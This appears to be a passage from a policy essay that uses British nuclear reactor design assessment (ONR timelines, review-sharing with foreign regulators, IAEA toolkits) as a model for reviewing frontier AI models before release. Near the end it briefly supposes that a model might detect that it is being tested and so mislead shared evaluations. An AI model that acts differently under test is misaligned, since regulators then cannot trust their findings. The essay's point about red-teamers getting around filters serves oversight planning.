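The regulators cause some delay themselves. ONR's guidance lists what can lengthen an assessment. Most of the causes are the vendor's fault, such as poor documents or slow answers. ONR has some interest in blaming vendors, but its list also includes a shortage of its own staff. The government also admits that regulators' capacity is limited and says it may make vendors compete for places if too many apply. Public consultation takes time even if the documents are perfect.

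ONR estimates that a mature design with good documents and a relevant foreign review could cut the time for a full assessment by at most half. If that is right, the review itself needs about two of the four years. Some of that time goes into improving the design. For example, if inspectors find that a protection system depends too much on computers, the vendor may spend months designing a backup, which is a benefit of the assessment even though it appears in the timetable as delay.

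### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single capabilities index. In 2026 it found that the median time in the lead on this index was about seven weeks. A full design assessment on the old four-year timetable would therefore span about 30 such periods, and a two-year assessment about 15.

| Length of review | Median tenures at the top |
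|---|---|
| Four years | About 30 |
| Two years | About 15 |
| Ten weeks | 1.4 |
| 30 days, as in the White House framework | 0.6 |

A review that takes longer than seven weeks can still be useful, because a hospital may go on using a model for a year after a better one appears. If every developer had to wait ten weeks, new models would overtake one another at the same pace, ten weeks later. No company would lose its place to a rival under the same rule, but the public would wait longer for useful improvements, and companies defending their networks would wait longer for a model that could find flaws in their software.

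With a two-year wait, though, customers would compare the newest approved model with foreign or downloadable models that were many generations ahead. Many would find a way to use those instead, so the regulator would be reviewing models they no longer wanted.

Some AI testing can go much faster than reactor testing, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once, which a reactor vendor can't do with a pressure vessel. One copy would need 500,000 hours to complete 50,000 ten-hour hacking exercises, but 1,000 copies running simultaneously would finish in about three weeks.

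People can't work in parallel as easily. Skilled attackers need time to get around the filters, and reviewers need time to read the safety case and argue with the developer about its results. Retraining a model that fails may take weeks more, and the regulator would then have to repeat many of the tests. Ten weeks is therefore plausible only for a well-prepared developer whose model passes. The developer would need to agree on the tests during training, as Salvador proposes, and have its documents ready at the start, as ONR now wants from reactor vendors.

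A legal deadline could give developers some certainty, but the model should not receive approval automatically if the regulator misses it, given the evidence from the FDA. The law could instead require the regulator to publish, after ten weeks, what it had found so far, what was still missing and who was responsible for supplying it. A developer with a good case could then complain about a slow regulator, and the public could see whether the developer had caused the delay.

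### Using another regulator's work

British and American nuclear regulators hope to save time by using each other's reviews. Under their September 2025 agreement, each is to lead on different parts of a review. If one has already assessed a design, the other is to accept as much of that work as it can.

In May 2026, the three British regulators (ONR, the Environment Agency and NRW) issued *Leveraging international regulators’ assessments*, which says that they may use a foreign review as evidence but must still reach their own decision. Until then, the vendor had to show how work done for a foreign regulator met British expectations. Now the regulators will also ask their foreign counterparts directly how they reached their conclusions.

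Regulators first consider how much of the foreign review they can see, because a heavily redacted report gives them little to rely on. They also consider how similar the other country's standards are, and how dangerous or novel the part under review is. Depending on the answers, they may only need to confirm a few points, or may have to carry out a full assessment of their own.

Holtec's fuel assemblies needed only a light check, because Framatome already makes them for reactors around the world and the American regulator had assessed them. ONR concentrated on whether Holtec would use them within the limits that experience had shown to be safe. The BWRX-300's reactor building needed more checking. Its walls are prefabricated steel modules filled with concrete, a method new to Britain. Canada had licensed construction of such a building in April 2025 after a joint review with the United States,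 but ONR still examined selected parts itself, according to Stephenson Harwood.

In August 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a toolkit to help regulators share reviews. ONR (2026) says the toolkit includes templates and methods for dealing with differences between national rules. In another document, the IAEA recommends citing international standards directly. ONR's AP1000 report cited ONR's own principles, which a foreign regulator would have to compare with its own rules. The BWRX-300 reports instead cite IAEA standards that both regulators know.

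AI reviews should be easier for countries to share than reactor reviews in one respect. A developer can give the British and American institutes exactly the same weights, while a reactor design may have to change from one country to the next. One institute could test biological risks while the other tested hacking, and each could repeat a sample of the other's work.

But AI has no established equivalent of the IAEA's standards, and the American framework would do badly on the British regulators' tests. Its criteria and test methods are secret, so a British reviewer couldn't judge whether an American finding of low risk meant the same thing in Britain. A foreign regulator can rely much more on a published test with full results than on a certificate based on secret criteria and methods.

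A regulator can also reuse its own earlier work. If a developer keeps the same data centre security, monitoring staff and access rules for its next model, the regulator only needs to check that nothing relevant has changed. Filters need closer review, because a filter that stopped an old model's dangerous answers may miss those of a more capable one. The new weights would need the fullest tests, because earlier reviews, foreign or domestic, provide the least evidence about them.

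Regulators that share reviews also share any mistakes in them. Many countries relied heavily on the American certification of the 737 MAX, so the same faulty aircraft was soon flying all over the world. If several AI regulators accepted one institute's tests without repeating any of them, they could all reach the same wrong conclusion because the test harness was poor or the model detected the test. ONR always checks a foreign review for technical accuracy and does more where the danger is greater. Doing the same would take an AI regulator a few days on most questions and perhaps a few weeks on those involving the greatest danger.
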